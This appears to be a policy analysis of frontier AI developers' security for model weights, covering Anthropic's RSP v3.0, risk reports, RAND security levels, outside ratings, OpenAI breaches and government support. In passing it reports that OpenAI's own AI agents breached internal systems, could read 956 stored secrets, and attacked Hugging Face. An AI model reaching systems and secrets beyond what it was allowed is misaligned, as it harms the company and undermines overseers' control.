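*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, reports Anthropic's view that some of its old commitments make sense only if other developers match them. Otherwise Anthropic might fall behind, which it thinks would be bad for safety. GovAI at first reacted rather negatively to the rewritten policy, but it stresses that Anthropic did not lower any protection already in place.

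According to a summary of its announcement, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic also gave a technical reason, citing RAND's judgement that robust protection against states is not yet possible. RAND was writing about SL5, so this is a good reason for Anthropic not to promise SL5 on its own, but a weaker one for not promising SL4, the level it recommends to the industry.

Even Anthropic's recommendation may be too low for its purpose. Anthropic wants developers with automated research to show that theft of their weights won't make a catastrophe significantly more likely, even if a top-tier state backs the thief. A model that could do the work of a research staff would be an obvious target for a top-priority state operation, and defending against one calls for SL5. Anthropic partly allows for this by saying that requirements should depend on the strongest plausible attacker.

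The policy makes some firmer commitments that depend on what competitors do. If Anthropic is about to develop a model that crosses the automated-research threshold, and has clear evidence that nobody else will do so soon, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is under control. It will also delay if necessary to match its competitors, provided it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. But if a single competitor adopts a much better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises only a "significant effort" to match it.

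These conditions may be hard to meet. AI Lab Watch points out that a company's security is opaque to outsiders, and that the company can't simply choose to demonstrate how good it is. Anthropic could therefore face a rival with excellent security and never have the "strong evidence" that would oblige it to catch up.

### The risk reports of February and August 2026

Anthropic published its second risk report on 14 August (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). Sophisticated insiders, and states using new chains of zero-day attacks, remain out of scope, according to both a detailed commentary on a security blog (*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026) and a news article (Faisal, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, 2026). Both also report Anthropic's statement that no frontier developer,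 itself included, meets the bar of defending against these attackers.

The exclusions had not changed since February, when Anthropic wrote that defending against these attackers would take investments "beyond what we've currently achieved". In its February section on weight security, Anthropic did not compare itself with other developers, so the statement about the whole industry appears to be new.

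Anthropic's admission that a foreign state could beat its defences is strong evidence, because the company knows those defences and gains little by telling customers and future investors about the weakness. Its statement about the other developers deserves less weight, because Anthropic has no evident way to inspect their systems and its own weakness looks less embarrassing if everyone shares it. Former employees of those companies may have told Anthropic a good deal, but it cites no such evidence.

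According to the blog's commentary, the August report lists the same ten controls as the February one, so the published list shows no new type of protection after six months. Anthropic could still have strengthened the controls without changing their descriptions. In February, Anthropic marked one redaction in the list, under the rule that a second employee must approve access. In August, it withheld caveats on six of the ten controls without saying which six. Anyone relying on a particular control, such as the limit on outgoing data, has to assume that it probably has an undisclosed exception.

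Anthropic also gave reasons to expect the problem to get harder. It is adding computing capacity at several providers, some with less mature security than others, which gives attackers more targets. Models are improving faster than defences. As the company makes it harder to misuse its models or learn from their answers, stealing the weights becomes more attractive by comparison.

That last effect is easy to see in its current products. According to the blog's commentary, Claude Fable 5, which is on general release, and Claude Mythos 5, which is available by invitation only, have identical weights. The difference is that Fable 5 has broader filters to block dangerous requests. Someone who stole the weights behind Fable 5 would have Mythos 5 and could run it without any of the filters. Restricting access to Mythos 5 therefore helps only as long as nobody steals the weights.

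Anthropic also has a model, "Model 2", that nobody outside the company can use. Axios reports that staff use it heavily for coding and generating data, and that the company has no plans to release it. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) quotes Anthropic's description of it as "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5". A foreign state can try to buy access to the other models, but theft may be the only way to get one like this.

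Outsiders have few ways to check any of this. Anthropic's policy requires an external review of a report only if the report covers models that have crossed the automated-research threshold and its redactions prevent readers from judging its conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can also request a review, but according to thezvi it had not done so for the August report.

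### The security roadmap

Anthropic publishes its plans for improvement in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, which it last updated on 19 October 2026. Its main security goal, "leveling up across the board", is to complete "a strong majority" of a list of important improvements by 1 July 2027. In October it added goals for the physical security of data centres and platform security. It said both matter more now that it is building its own data centres and running more software directly on physical machines, which cloud companies would otherwise secure for it.

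Another goal, due on 1 January 2027, is to keep central records of all critical AI development and have AI search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by insiders. This could help against the attackers ASL-3 leaves out, because a disloyal employee with valid permissions may be easier to recognise from a pattern of behaviour than to block with an access rule. It can also help against a state that has recruited an employee. But monitoring may reveal a theft only after it has happened.

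Anthropic has also reported progress on some of its more experimental work. Besides testing isolated environments, it has built a prototype that checks whether a model's outputs come from a particular set of weights. It has begun cryptographically signing the text that passes between its internal systems, which has exposed one rare, harmless fault. These measures help detect tampering but would do little to stop someone from copying the weights.

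The roadmap is a weak basis for judging Anthropic's future security level. The company describes its goals as public targets that it will grade itself against, not hard commitments. It doesn't say which attackers the July 2027 improvements should stop, and the list of improvements is secret. Completing most of them could bring the company to SL4 or only make its SL3 security more reliable.

Anthropic considers it plausible that its systems could fully automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. It expects to have reached most of its roadmap goals by then, but the goals it names don't include the main security goal, which is due several months later. Its systems could therefore reach the threshold that calls for SL4 across the industry before Anthropic finishes its current round of improvements.

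The public version of the roadmap is redacted, but all full-time employees can read the full version. Anthropic therefore has to assume that a foreign service with an agent on the staff can read it too. Anthropic has narrowed internal access to its risk reports. Since July, its policy has required it to share the unredacted text with at least 200 employees, whereas previously all staff with regular clearance received it.

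### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the others

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a "High" security standard, and OpenAI promises a "Critical" one for more dangerous models. AI Lab Watch, which described the framework before February 2026, found that OpenAI didn't say which attackers the High standard should stop or which it excluded. The High standard covers sensible subjects, but in such general terms that an outsider would struggle to tell whether OpenAI met it. OpenAI had not yet defined the Critical standard.

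The thresholds for Critical are very high. In cybersecurity, a model reaches it if it can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. In AI research, one test is whether models can produce a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keep that up for several months. In August 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. If OpenAI was using its framework's definition, it was already close to needing a security standard that it had promised. As of AI Lab Watch's writing, it had not set that standard.

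Google DeepMind uses RAND's scale more directly than any other developer. According to AI Lab Watch, the company's Frontier Safety Framework recommends security "generally aligned with" a RAND level, from SL2 to SL4, for each dangerous capability. It reserves SL4 for AI that can do AI research with almost no human involvement, and SL3 for slightly less capable systems. This makes DeepMind's intentions the easiest to compare with an outside rating. But the company repeatedly describes the levels as recommendations, gives few details of how it would reach them, and doesn't say which level it has reached.

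Meta, Microsoft and xAI published shorter security commitments in 2025 and may have revised them since. Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework, from February, called for protection against most cybercrime groups and insider threats once a model posed a high risk, and said that security for critical-risk models needed further work. xAI's Risk Management Framework, from August, described the company's security as sufficient to stop a motivated non-state actor from stealing critical information about its models, a claim that does not cover states.

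Meta's Frontier AI Framework, also from February 2025, promised protection against hacking and theft for models in its two highest risk categories but did not specify which kinds of attacker. For the most dangerous models, it limited the promise to what was technically feasible and commercially practicable. Meta has published the weights of many of its models, so theft matters only for those whose weights it keeps private.

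### Translating a company's label into a RAND level

ASL-3 is not equivalent to SL3, despite the shared number. ASL-3 is meant to stop most criminal syndicates, a goal well above SL2. But SL3 also requires stopping insiders with significant access, and Anthropic excludes most of them from ASL-3. As Anthropic describes it, ASL-3 therefore lies somewhere between SL2 and SL3. That is consistent with the outside ratings of at or just below level 3, which Anthropic disputes.

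Comparing the controls gives a more uneven result. Anthropic already restricts employees' devices to approved applications, which RAND doesn't require until SL4. But RAND's SL3 benchmark sets strict caps on how many people can reach the weights, and Anthropic publishes no such numbers. Since each RAND level includes every measure in the levels below, a company can have several SL4 controls and still not meet SL3.

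The same label can also cover copies of a model with different levels of protection. In February, Anthropic's strongest models were available through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as from Anthropic itself. Anthropic also had versions for national security work on Amazon's secret and top-secret clouds, whose users needed at least a Secret clearance. Those copies may be much better protected than the commercial ones, but that makes little difference if a thief can steal similar weights from an ordinary commercial server.

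A company's security standard can't be translated into a security level (SL) if it names no attackers. AI Lab Watch guessed that OpenAI's High standard sounded like SL2 or slightly better, but it was interpreting general language, and OpenAI's real defences could be much stronger or weaker. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard can't be used to derive a level for algorithmic insights either, because Anthropic defines its security goal in terms of model weights. Its 2024 plans included restricting employees' access to training techniques, but it has never claimed a level of protection for those techniques.

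### Why no developer plans for SL5

None of these frameworks commits a developer to reaching SL5. AI Lab Watch argues that competition is the main reason, because a company that accepted slower research when its rivals did not would fall behind. The blog allows for one exception, that strong security might make a company the US government's preferred partner.

According to the same argument, weak security will become much more harmful once AI can speed up AI research. The blog considers models that help a developer as much as making its employees ten times faster would. Overall progress would then be only about three times faster, because computing power matters more than labour. If rivals can steal such a model immediately, its developer has no lead left and can't slow down to work on safety without being overtaken.

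Suppose two equally strong developers would each lose 20 per cent of their research speed under SL5. If both adopt it, neither gains on the other, but if only one does, it completes 80 projects for every 100 its rival completes. Both might prefer a world in which everyone has SL5, but each does better for now if only the other adopts it. An agreement could solve this if each could check that the other was complying. AI Lab Watch doubts that companies could trust one another to comply, since they can't see each other's security.

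The companies' policies support the argument. DeepMind says its decision to adopt the protections it recommends may depend on whether others adopt them. OpenAI reserves the right to lower its safeguards if it confirms that a rival has released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, but it must announce the change and stay more protective than that rival. Anthropic's policy had a similar clause for years before the rewrite. An Anthropic employee wrote in a personal post that the company could always revise its commitments if others did not match them, although readers easily got the impression that the commitments were binding. AI Lab Watch had predicted that companies would probably abandon their plans for strong security, and Anthropic has since withdrawn the most ambitious of these plans.

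Competition is probably only part of the explanation. Even without rivals, a company might not promise a level of security that RAND considered out of reach. Competition also gives a developer a reason to buy some protection against states, because a competitor with a stolen copy of its best model can catch up at once.

AI Lab Watch would like companies to say what security they would think appropriate if competition were not a problem, and to admit when they fall short of it. Anthropic's current policy comes close, with separate lists for the industry and for itself. But AI Lab Watch expected companies to name SL5 for models that make their staff ten times faster, and Anthropic names SL4 for fully automated research.

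Developers say they are working to improve their security. Faisal relays Anthropic's statement, without a figure, that it is investing heavily to reach the standard that no developer yet meets. Anthropic makes a better case for gradual progress in its roadmap, where it argues that security depends on the weakest link, so a company has to get many small things right. An isolated network would indeed be poor value if an attacker could still get in through a badly managed laptop, and the improvements needed for SL4 are also needed for SL5.

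AI Lab Watch accepts that developers don't need SL5 yet, but argues that it takes so long to build that gradual improvement alone won't have it ready when they do. A company could make gradual improvements and prepare for SL5 at the same time, but the two compete for the same staff, as they did at Anthropic in May.

The table compares the six frameworks. The entries for OpenAI and Google DeepMind are based on AI Lab Watch's description from before February 2026, and those for Meta, Microsoft and xAI are based on the 2025 texts of their frameworks.

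| Developer | Attackers it aims to stop | Attackers it excludes | What triggers stronger security | Use of RAND's scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | Most non-state attackers | States that target it, about ten groups with state-level resources, sophisticated insiders | Novel weapons or automated research, but with no promised level | SL4, as a recommendation to the industry only |
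| OpenAI | Not specified | Not specified | "Critical" capabilities, for a standard not yet defined | None |
| Google DeepMind | Those matching the recommended RAND level | Those above that level | A separate threshold for each dangerous capability | SL2 to SL4, as recommendations |
| Meta | Hackers and thieves, with no class named | Not specified | High or critical risk of a catastrophic outcome | None |
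| Microsoft | Most cybercrime groups and insider threats, for high-risk models | Not specified | High or critical risk from a tracked capability | No level given, but the wording resembles SL3 |
| xAI | Motivated non-state actors | States, by implication | No higher level described | None |

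## What outside assessments and known breaches show

Outsiders can test a developer's account of its security against external reviews and what intruders have accessed. Most public evidence of both kinds dates from the second half of 2026.

### The Financial Times report

The Financial Times report of 4 December 2026 gives the most specific public rating of any frontier developer. According to Faisal, two people familiar with security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic told the newspaper that both companies were at or just below SL3. ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026) describes the reviews as new. Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied how both companies protect themselves, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully" at SL3, which she called well below what a company needs against a state as capable as China.

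Anthropic disputed the newspaper's description of the assessments and said RAND had made them without access to its internal systems. Reuters could not verify the report, and neither company immediately answered its questions.

Many outlets have repeated the story, but they all rely on the same article, so they don't confirm it. The public evidence for the rating therefore comes from two unnamed people and one named expert, Rosen, who may not be an independent source because she could have seen the same reviews. If Anthropic is right that RAND did the assessments, the reviewers at least understood the scale, because RAND wrote it.

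The difference between "at" and "just below" SL3 changes the measured gap because RAND's scale has no half levels. A company that falls slightly short of SL3 has formally reached only SL2, so if it needs SL5, its protection gap is three levels instead of two. In practice, a company that lacks one or two SL3 measures is much better protected than one that has barely reached SL2, but both have the same whole-number gap. Retellings add to the confusion. For example, Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, writes "at or below" level 3, which could mean anything from SL1 to SL3.

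Anthropic could fall short of SL3 solely because its ASL-3 standard does not cover threats from most insiders with access to the weights. OpenAI has published no similar list of exclusions, so outsiders can only guess where it falls short.

The rating covers only model weights. In the same week, on 2 December, the US National Security Agency warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies pose a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems. A mathematical discovery of that kind may fit into a few pages, so a company could protect its weights at SL3 and still lose the discovery through a copied document or a careless conversation.

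### What reviewers can learn without access

A reviewer with no access to a company's systems can still read its policies, interview former employees and suppliers, and study how its products behave. It is much easier to show from these sources that a company has not reached a given security level than to show that it has.

If a company lacks even one important security measure, there is good reason to doubt that it has reached a given security level. Outside reviewers can sometimes identify such a gap. For example, Thiergart and colleagues found that no current AI chip has the security features their draft SL5 Standard requires. If that finding is right, no developer meets the draft standard.

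Confirming that a company has reached a security level requires checking every measure. At SL3, a reviewer would need to know how many people can copy the weights, how fast data can leave the machines that hold them, and whether anyone has quietly made exceptions. Most of these facts are visible only from inside the company. Even a complete inspection would leave some doubt, because a company can install every measure on RAND's list and misconfigure one.

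The conclusion that OpenAI and Anthropic are below SL4 is therefore more reliable than the conclusion that they are close to SL3. Anthropic's objection weakens the SL3 conclusion much more than the SL4 one, which Anthropic's own risk reports support.

The objection also doesn't show that the reviewers rated Anthropic too low. Reviewers with inside access might raise the rating, because companies hide some of their best defences, such as decoy files. But they would also see neglected servers, forgotten accounts and rules that staff ignore, which could lower it. Anthropic could settle part of the dispute by giving independent reviewers access and publishing the resulting level without the details.

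Outsiders have less information about OpenAI. AI Lab Watch's earlier guess, based on the wording of OpenAI's policy, roughly matches the newspaper's rating, but two estimates made with so little inside information could easily share the same error.

### A complaint about spending

Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser who also led intelligence operations at the National Security Agency, told the Financial Times that she saw a mismatch between what the companies say about risk and what they spend on cybersecurity. Hers is the only judgement in the newspaper's report that concerns money. Mehta quotes her as saying that the companies "could do a lot more" and should have to.

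Neuberger complained about the spending gap, but the accounts of her remarks include no security budget, and no developer has published one. She may have private knowledge of what the companies spend. If she inferred low spending from weak protection, she could be wrong, because a company can spend heavily and still have weak protection while it waits for its buildings and chips, like the fictional Company A.

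Her claim that the companies could do more is easier to support, at least for Anthropic. Its cash, short-term investments and available credit on 30 September totalled about 43 times the high-case yearly cost of SL5 for the hypothetical Company C, so a shortage of money is unlikely to be the obstacle.

According to Mehta, Rosen thinks the companies need to isolate their systems from outside networks, control their supply chains more tightly and restrict what employees can access, all of which could slow model development. These are also among the main measures in RAND's upper levels. Rosen wants the government to help with classified threat assessments and specialist expertise.

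### An earlier warning about data centres

*America's Superintelligence Project*, a 2025 report, reached a similar conclusion about states by examining American AI data centres instead of companies. According to TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, it found that attackers could steal or spy on models at today's top sites, or disable a site for months with a relatively cheap attack.

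The report's authors told TIME that even the most advanced sites then under construction, including OpenAI's Stargate project, were probably vulnerable to the same attacks. One of them, Edouard Harris, warned that companies could end up with dozens of sites that they cannot make secure enough. If he is right, a low rating today could persist for years, because a developer would have to replace buildings as well as improve its software.

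The report's findings cannot be converted into a RAND level, because half of its warning is about sabotage and RAND's levels measure protection against the theft of weights. A data centre that is easy to disable might still protect its files well. An unredacted version of the report circulated inside the White House, but the public version is redacted, so readers cannot check all the evidence for the most serious claims.

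### Three breaches at OpenAI

Unlike ratings, which are opinions about what would happen in an attack, a breach shows what did happen, though only for one route on one occasion. The three breaches below all happened at OpenAI, but that doesn't show that OpenAI is the easiest developer to break into. A company that invites testers, or whose employees talk to reporters, will have more publicly known breaches than one that keeps quiet.

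In July 2026, three researchers at Hacktron AI, a security start-up, got into an OpenAI employee's ChatGPT account and from there into the company's internal code. They were taking part in OpenAI's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders who find and report flaws. The operation began on 23 July, when they found a flaw connected to the outside supplier of OpenAI's discussion forum, according to International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI paid them $6,500, fixed the flaws and cancelled the affected login sessions.

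Hacktron needed less than 72 hours to get from the first discovery to the code, according to its statement in CBS News' *AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI released a patch within 14 hours of the researchers' report, as Deutscher (2026), in *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI’s GitHub repository using Claude*, notes. (Deutscher puts these events in June, but the other accounts put them in July.)

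The weakness was probably open to others, including less scrupulous people, for much longer than three days. Deutscher reports that a fix for one of the flaws had existed for about a year, but the supplier had not adopted it.

OpenAI and the press give different descriptions of what the researchers reached. People familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal that the code repository holds OpenAI's "algorithmic secrets". They also said it holds no model weights, according to 张's *3个人+Claude，攻进OpenAI核心代码库！AI正在降低黑客门槛*. OpenAI said its review found only limited reading of code changes and of information about its private repositories.

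Both descriptions can be true, since one is about what the repository contains and the other is about what the researchers read. The researchers stopped reading when they realised they might be looking at sensitive data, whereas a spy with the same access would have continued. To prove they had got in, they had proposed adding their team's name to a document, but OpenAI did not accept the change.

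In May 2026, attackers compromised two OpenAI employees' devices as part of a large campaign against widely used software packages. According to Windows Report's *OpenAI Confirms Employee Devices Were Breached in Massive npm Supply-Chain Attack*, OpenAI said the attackers reached a limited part of its internal source code and stole a small number of credentials. OpenAI found no evidence that they had compromised customer data, production systems or its core intellectual property. The campaign did not single out OpenAI, so the attackers may not have known at first what they had reached.

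In 2023, a hacker got into the online forum that OpenAI employees used for confidential discussions and took details of how the company designs its AI. *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* (Jackson, 2024) reports that the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. The news site CryptoSlate reports that the hacker did not reach any code either. Executives told the staff and the board that April. They did not tell the public or the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no link to a foreign government and had taken nothing about customers or partners.

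The news accounts do not cover how long the 2023 intrusion lasted or how OpenAI discovered it. The description of the hacker as a private individual comes from OpenAI itself, and a state can work through someone who appears to be one.

| Breach | Attacker | Rough class | What the attacker reached | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff forum, 2023 | A private individual, in OpenAI's judgement | OC1 or OC2 | Discussions of how OpenAI designs its AI | Not reached |
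| Software packages, May 2026 | Unidentified attackers in a mass campaign | OC2 or OC3 | Two devices, some internal code, a few credentials | No sign of access |
| Hacktron, July 2026 | Three security researchers | About OC2 | An employee's account and internal code | Not in the repository |

The classes in the table are estimates. Hacktron's team spent at most nine person-days (three people for three days). RAND's OC2 attacker is one capable person working for several weeks, and even three working weeks would be 15 person-days. The researchers probably had more specialised skills than RAND envisaged for OC2, but they used far less time and money than an OC3 operation would.

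OpenAI's own AI agents also breached its internal systems in 2026 and could read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

### What a weak attacker's success implies

Because RAND's attacker classes are cumulative, a stronger class must have at least as good a chance of success as a weaker one against the same asset at the same time:

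**p(OC1) ≤ p(OC2) ≤ p(OC3) ≤ p(OC4) ≤ p(OC5)**

If three people can reach a company's code in three days, we can conclude that a state can too, even without having observed a state attack. But a company that has repelled every criminal gang for a year has learned little about how it would fare against an intelligence service.

But one successful attack does not prove that a company is below a given security level. SL2 means stopping most attacks by professional opportunists, not all of them. If a company stops 99 per cent of such attempts and 100 teams try in a year, the chance that at least one gets in is about 63 per cent. The public seldom hears about the failed attempts. To estimate a company's level from breaches, an analyst has to know how many attempts there were, and bug bounty programmes encourage many.

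How secure a developer is depends as much on the asset being protected as on the attacker. All three breaches at OpenAI exposed methods, designs or code, and none is known to have exposed weights, so they are much stronger evidence about RAND's separate levels for algorithmic insights than about the SL rating in the Financial Times. This pattern would be expected from Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' work, since insights are harder to confine than weights. OpenAI could be near SL3 for weights and a level or two lower for insights.

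Still, the employee account and company code involved in the July breach could bring an attacker a real step closer to the weights, because code can show where a company keeps its most valuable files and who can open them. RAND's experts defined success as getting a real step closer.

How much such a step helps depends on the attacker. In a hypothetical example, three independent barriers protect the weights. A state has an 80 per cent chance of getting through each, and a criminal gang has a 30 per cent chance. The last column shows what happens if the outermost barrier is open.

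| Attacker | Three barriers | Two barriers |
|---|---|---|
| State | 51% | 64% |
| Criminal gang | 2.7% | 9% |

The gang's chances more than triple, while the state's rise by only a quarter. A breach of an outer defence should therefore change an analyst's view of weaker attackers more than of the strongest states, which RAND's experts already expected to get through.

Hacktron told OpenAI what it had done, so its success also does not show whether OpenAI would have noticed a silent intruder. A large part of the difference between criminal and state attackers is how hard they are to detect. A company that notices an intruder within a day can cut off access before much data leaves, even if it could not keep the intruder out.

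Breaches also become less informative as companies fix the weaknesses they exposed. OpenAI has closed the route Hacktron used, so it is no longer a current weakness. But if one small team found a route in three days, there were probably others. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said a subsequent security audit had found and fixed several serious problems. 张 reports that the company moved a quarter of its production engineers to defensive work after the Hacktron breach and an attack by its AI agents on the platform Hugging Face. A count of security staff might miss this large increase in effort, because the engineers belong to other teams.

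### Attackers with better models

Hacktron's chief technology officer, Mohan Pedhapati, understated his team's advantages when he described them as three ordinary people with subscriptions to AI coding tools. They run a company that finds security flaws and benefits from the publicity, and they used a version of Claude that Anthropic offers only to qualified security professionals.

According to their timeline, Claude Opus 4.8 failed to produce a working attack on OpenAI's forum on 23 July. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 that evening, and the new model succeeded the next day. OpenAI's defences had not changed overnight, but they were no longer strong enough to stop the same three people.

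If AI lets a small team do what took a large one when RAND defined its attacker classes in 2024, a company can fall to a lower security level even if its defences stay the same. Joshua Saxe, chief technology officer of the AI security company Abundant Security, told the Wall Street Journal that until last year only a few thousand experts could find flaws of this kind. AI agents now give less skilled people that ability. According to the security company ThreatDown, criminals can buy access to accounts with similar AI tools for as little as $800, well within the $10,000 budget of an OC2 attacker.

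Developers can use the same models to find flaws in their own systems, and they often get access to the models before attackers do. But a defender and its suppliers have to install each fix on every affected system, and the supplier of OpenAI's forum had left one uninstalled for about a year. Any rating therefore needs a date. A rating from before the release of a much more capable model may now be too high, even if it was accurate at the time.

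### Why no known theft is weak evidence

No state is publicly known to have stolen a frontier model's weights. How reassuring that is depends on how likely the public would be to hear of a theft. If *t* is the estimated probability, before considering the silence, that a theft has occurred, and *d* is the probability that a theft would be public by now, then:

**probability of a theft, given that none is known = t(1 − d) ÷ (1 − td)**

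Suppose an analyst starts with a 30 per cent probability that some state has stolen a model. If nine in ten such thefts would be public by now, the absence of public reports cuts the probability to about 4 per cent. If only one in ten would be, the probability falls only to about 28 per cent, so the absence of reports is weak evidence against theft.

The second case is probably closer to reality. The public learns of a theft only if somebody notices it and somebody then discloses it. If a developer has a 40 per cent chance of noticing a state's theft, and the public has a 30 per cent chance of hearing about one that a developer noticed, *d* is only 12 per cent. The 40 and 30 per cent figures are assumptions, but a low *d* fits what many of RAND's experts said about how rarely such attacks become public.

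The 2023 breach at OpenAI shows that a company can keep even a detected intrusion private for at least 15 months. OpenAI's staff knew by April 2023, and the public found out in July 2024 because people spoke anonymously to the New York Times. One of OpenAI's reasons for silence was that the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. The same reasoning could have kept a theft of model weights private, since weights are not customer records.

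Government agencies might detect what a developer misses, but former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July 2026 that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*). Constantin relays a similar warning from the chief executive of the intelligence company Strider, who says spies target large technology companies "in the same way" as countries. Strider has a commercial interest in that message, but the former officials made the same point without one. Neither they nor Strider's chief executive gives a number of successful thefts.

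A state that had stolen a model would also have good reason to hide the theft. If the developer found out, it would look for the way in and close it, and the state would lose its chance to steal the next model.

### Copied answers are not stolen weights

US agencies reported in September 2026 that rivals had been copying the outputs of American models, a practice called distillation. This doesn't prove that the weights are insecure, because the copier uses the service that the developer sells to everyone and doesn't need to reach the servers that store the weights.

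A developer's exposure to distillation depends on whether customers can buy enough of its model's answers, regardless of how well it protects its weights. Perfect SL5 protection would not prevent distillation, but selling no access to the model would, even if the weights were almost unprotected.

Distillation is also much easier to detect than weight theft, because every question passes through the developer's systems and leaves a record, while a careful thief tries to leave none. Distillation would therefore probably be reported more often than weight theft even if both were common.

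Distillation suggests that the company doing it does not have the model's weights, since a company with a full copy would have little need to collect the model's answers. It is much weaker evidence that the company's government lacks the weights, because an intelligence service that had stolen them might keep them for its own use rather than risk exposing the theft by sharing them.

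## What private spending cannot buy

Anthropic could probably afford the private cost of SL5, but money cannot buy everything that would help a developer defend against a foreign state. Governments have secret information about attackers and legal powers that companies lack. RAND judged in 2024 that reaching SL5 would probably require help from the national security community, and Rosen has since called for some of that help. The table covers six forms of government help as they work in the United States, where most leading Western developers have their headquarters.

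| Government input | Attacks it mainly addresses | US body in control | What stops a company acting alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified intelligence on attackers | State operations (OC4 and OC5), especially those using zero-days | The agency that holds the information, such as the NSA | Only cleared people may see it, and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, bars companies from spying on attackers' computers |
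| Security clearances | Planted and recruited employees (OC3 to OC5) | For most contractors, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) | Only the government can grant a clearance or search its own intelligence files |
| Surveillance and arrest | Bribery, extortion, planted employees and bugging (mostly OC4 and OC5) | The FBI, with the courts | Wiretapping law, and very limited private powers of arrest |
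| Test attacks by a signals agency | State hacking (OC4 and OC5) | The NSA and US Cyber Command | Private testers need the consent of everyone whose systems they enter |
| Accreditation of classified facilities | Physical entry and eavesdropping (OC4 and OC5) | DCSA and the intelligence agencies | A company needs a sponsor and a reason to hold classified information |
| Deterrence | All state operations | The president, with the State, Treasury and Justice Departments | Companies cannot impose sanctions or prosecute, and hacking back is illegal |

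### Classified intelligence

Intelligence agencies can sometimes see an attack from the attacker's side, for instance by reading the planners' messages, while a developer sees only what reaches its own systems. The RAND report *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) divides threat information into tactical, operational and strategic. Tactical information, such as the internet addresses an attacker is using, helps a security team block a current attack. Operational information describes the methods of a whole campaign. Strategic information covers which states want the models and how hard they are trying to get them.

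An industry expert told Mitch and colleagues that the government shares too much tactical data, which companies can often get for themselves, and too little strategic analysis. Better strategic analysis would help a developer decide which security level it needs. If an agency learned that a state had made one company's weights a top priority, that company would need SL5, even if the attacks it had detected looked ordinary.

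The government may also know about flaws in the developer's software. RAND cites research in which the median zero-day stayed hidden from outsiders for five years after somebody found it. The US government has a formal process for deciding whether to disclose such a flaw or keep it secret for its own operations, and a developer can't pay to learn about the ones it keeps secret.

Agencies can share secret information with a company in two ways. They can clear some of its staff, who read the material in a secure room but can't repeat it to uncleared colleagues. Or they can write a "tearline", a declassified version that leaves out how the agency knows. Mitch and colleagues describe how tearlines could work for AI developers. An intelligence agency would write one about a campaign of fraudulent emails, and a lead agency would send it to the developers' security teams. The teams would search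 their systems for the signs it describes and report back, even if they found nothing. The lead agency would remove the companies' names and pass the combined findings to the intelligence agencies.

By 2025 Google and Microsoft were already taking part in classified sharing, but newer developers may lack the cleared staff and secure rooms it requires. Other warnings are public. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, issued one about distillation. They attributed the practice to six China-based companies that had targeted Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). The agencies called the tactics "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" (Kelley, 2026, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets,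 intel agencies warn*). But a warning about distillation does little to help a company find a spy trying to copy the weights.

Developers also exchange details of threats and vulnerabilities under an agreement through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In *The AI Security Landscape*, testimony given to Congress in June, the forum's director, Meserole (2026), said that many developers also have voluntary channels to the government, including to CAISI, its AI testing centre. Meserole also asked for clear guidance on what antitrust and export-control law allows companies to tell one another. Legal uncertainty can therefore slow even the exchange of information that companies already have.

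Some of the people Mitch and colleagues interviewed found the number of government contact points confusing, and their report recommends a single lead agency for AI developers. In October 2026 President Trump chose the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, to lead a new AI task force, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence Force' on AI* (2026). Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA. But the task force will also consult consumers, religious organisations and infrastructure companies, so it is unclear how much of its work will concern developers' security.

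### Clearances and background checks

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency investigates people for security clearances using records that companies can't search. It then keeps checking criminal, financial and terrorism databases for new warning signs. Only US citizens are eligible, which excludes many AI researchers.

Mitch and colleagues suggest two alternatives. DCSA could check researchers for links to foreign intelligence services without granting a clearance, and let the company decide how to respond. This might work for foreign nationals, but DCSA would need new legal authority. Or companies could submit names for a pass-or-fail check against security databases, as chemical plants once had to. The chemical programme identified at least ten people with suspected links to terrorism who had sought access to the plants.

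Either check could catch an agent the government already suspects. It would probably miss one with a clean record, or an honest employee a foreign service recruits a year later. It would also flag some innocent people, because the databases contain incomplete and outdated entries.

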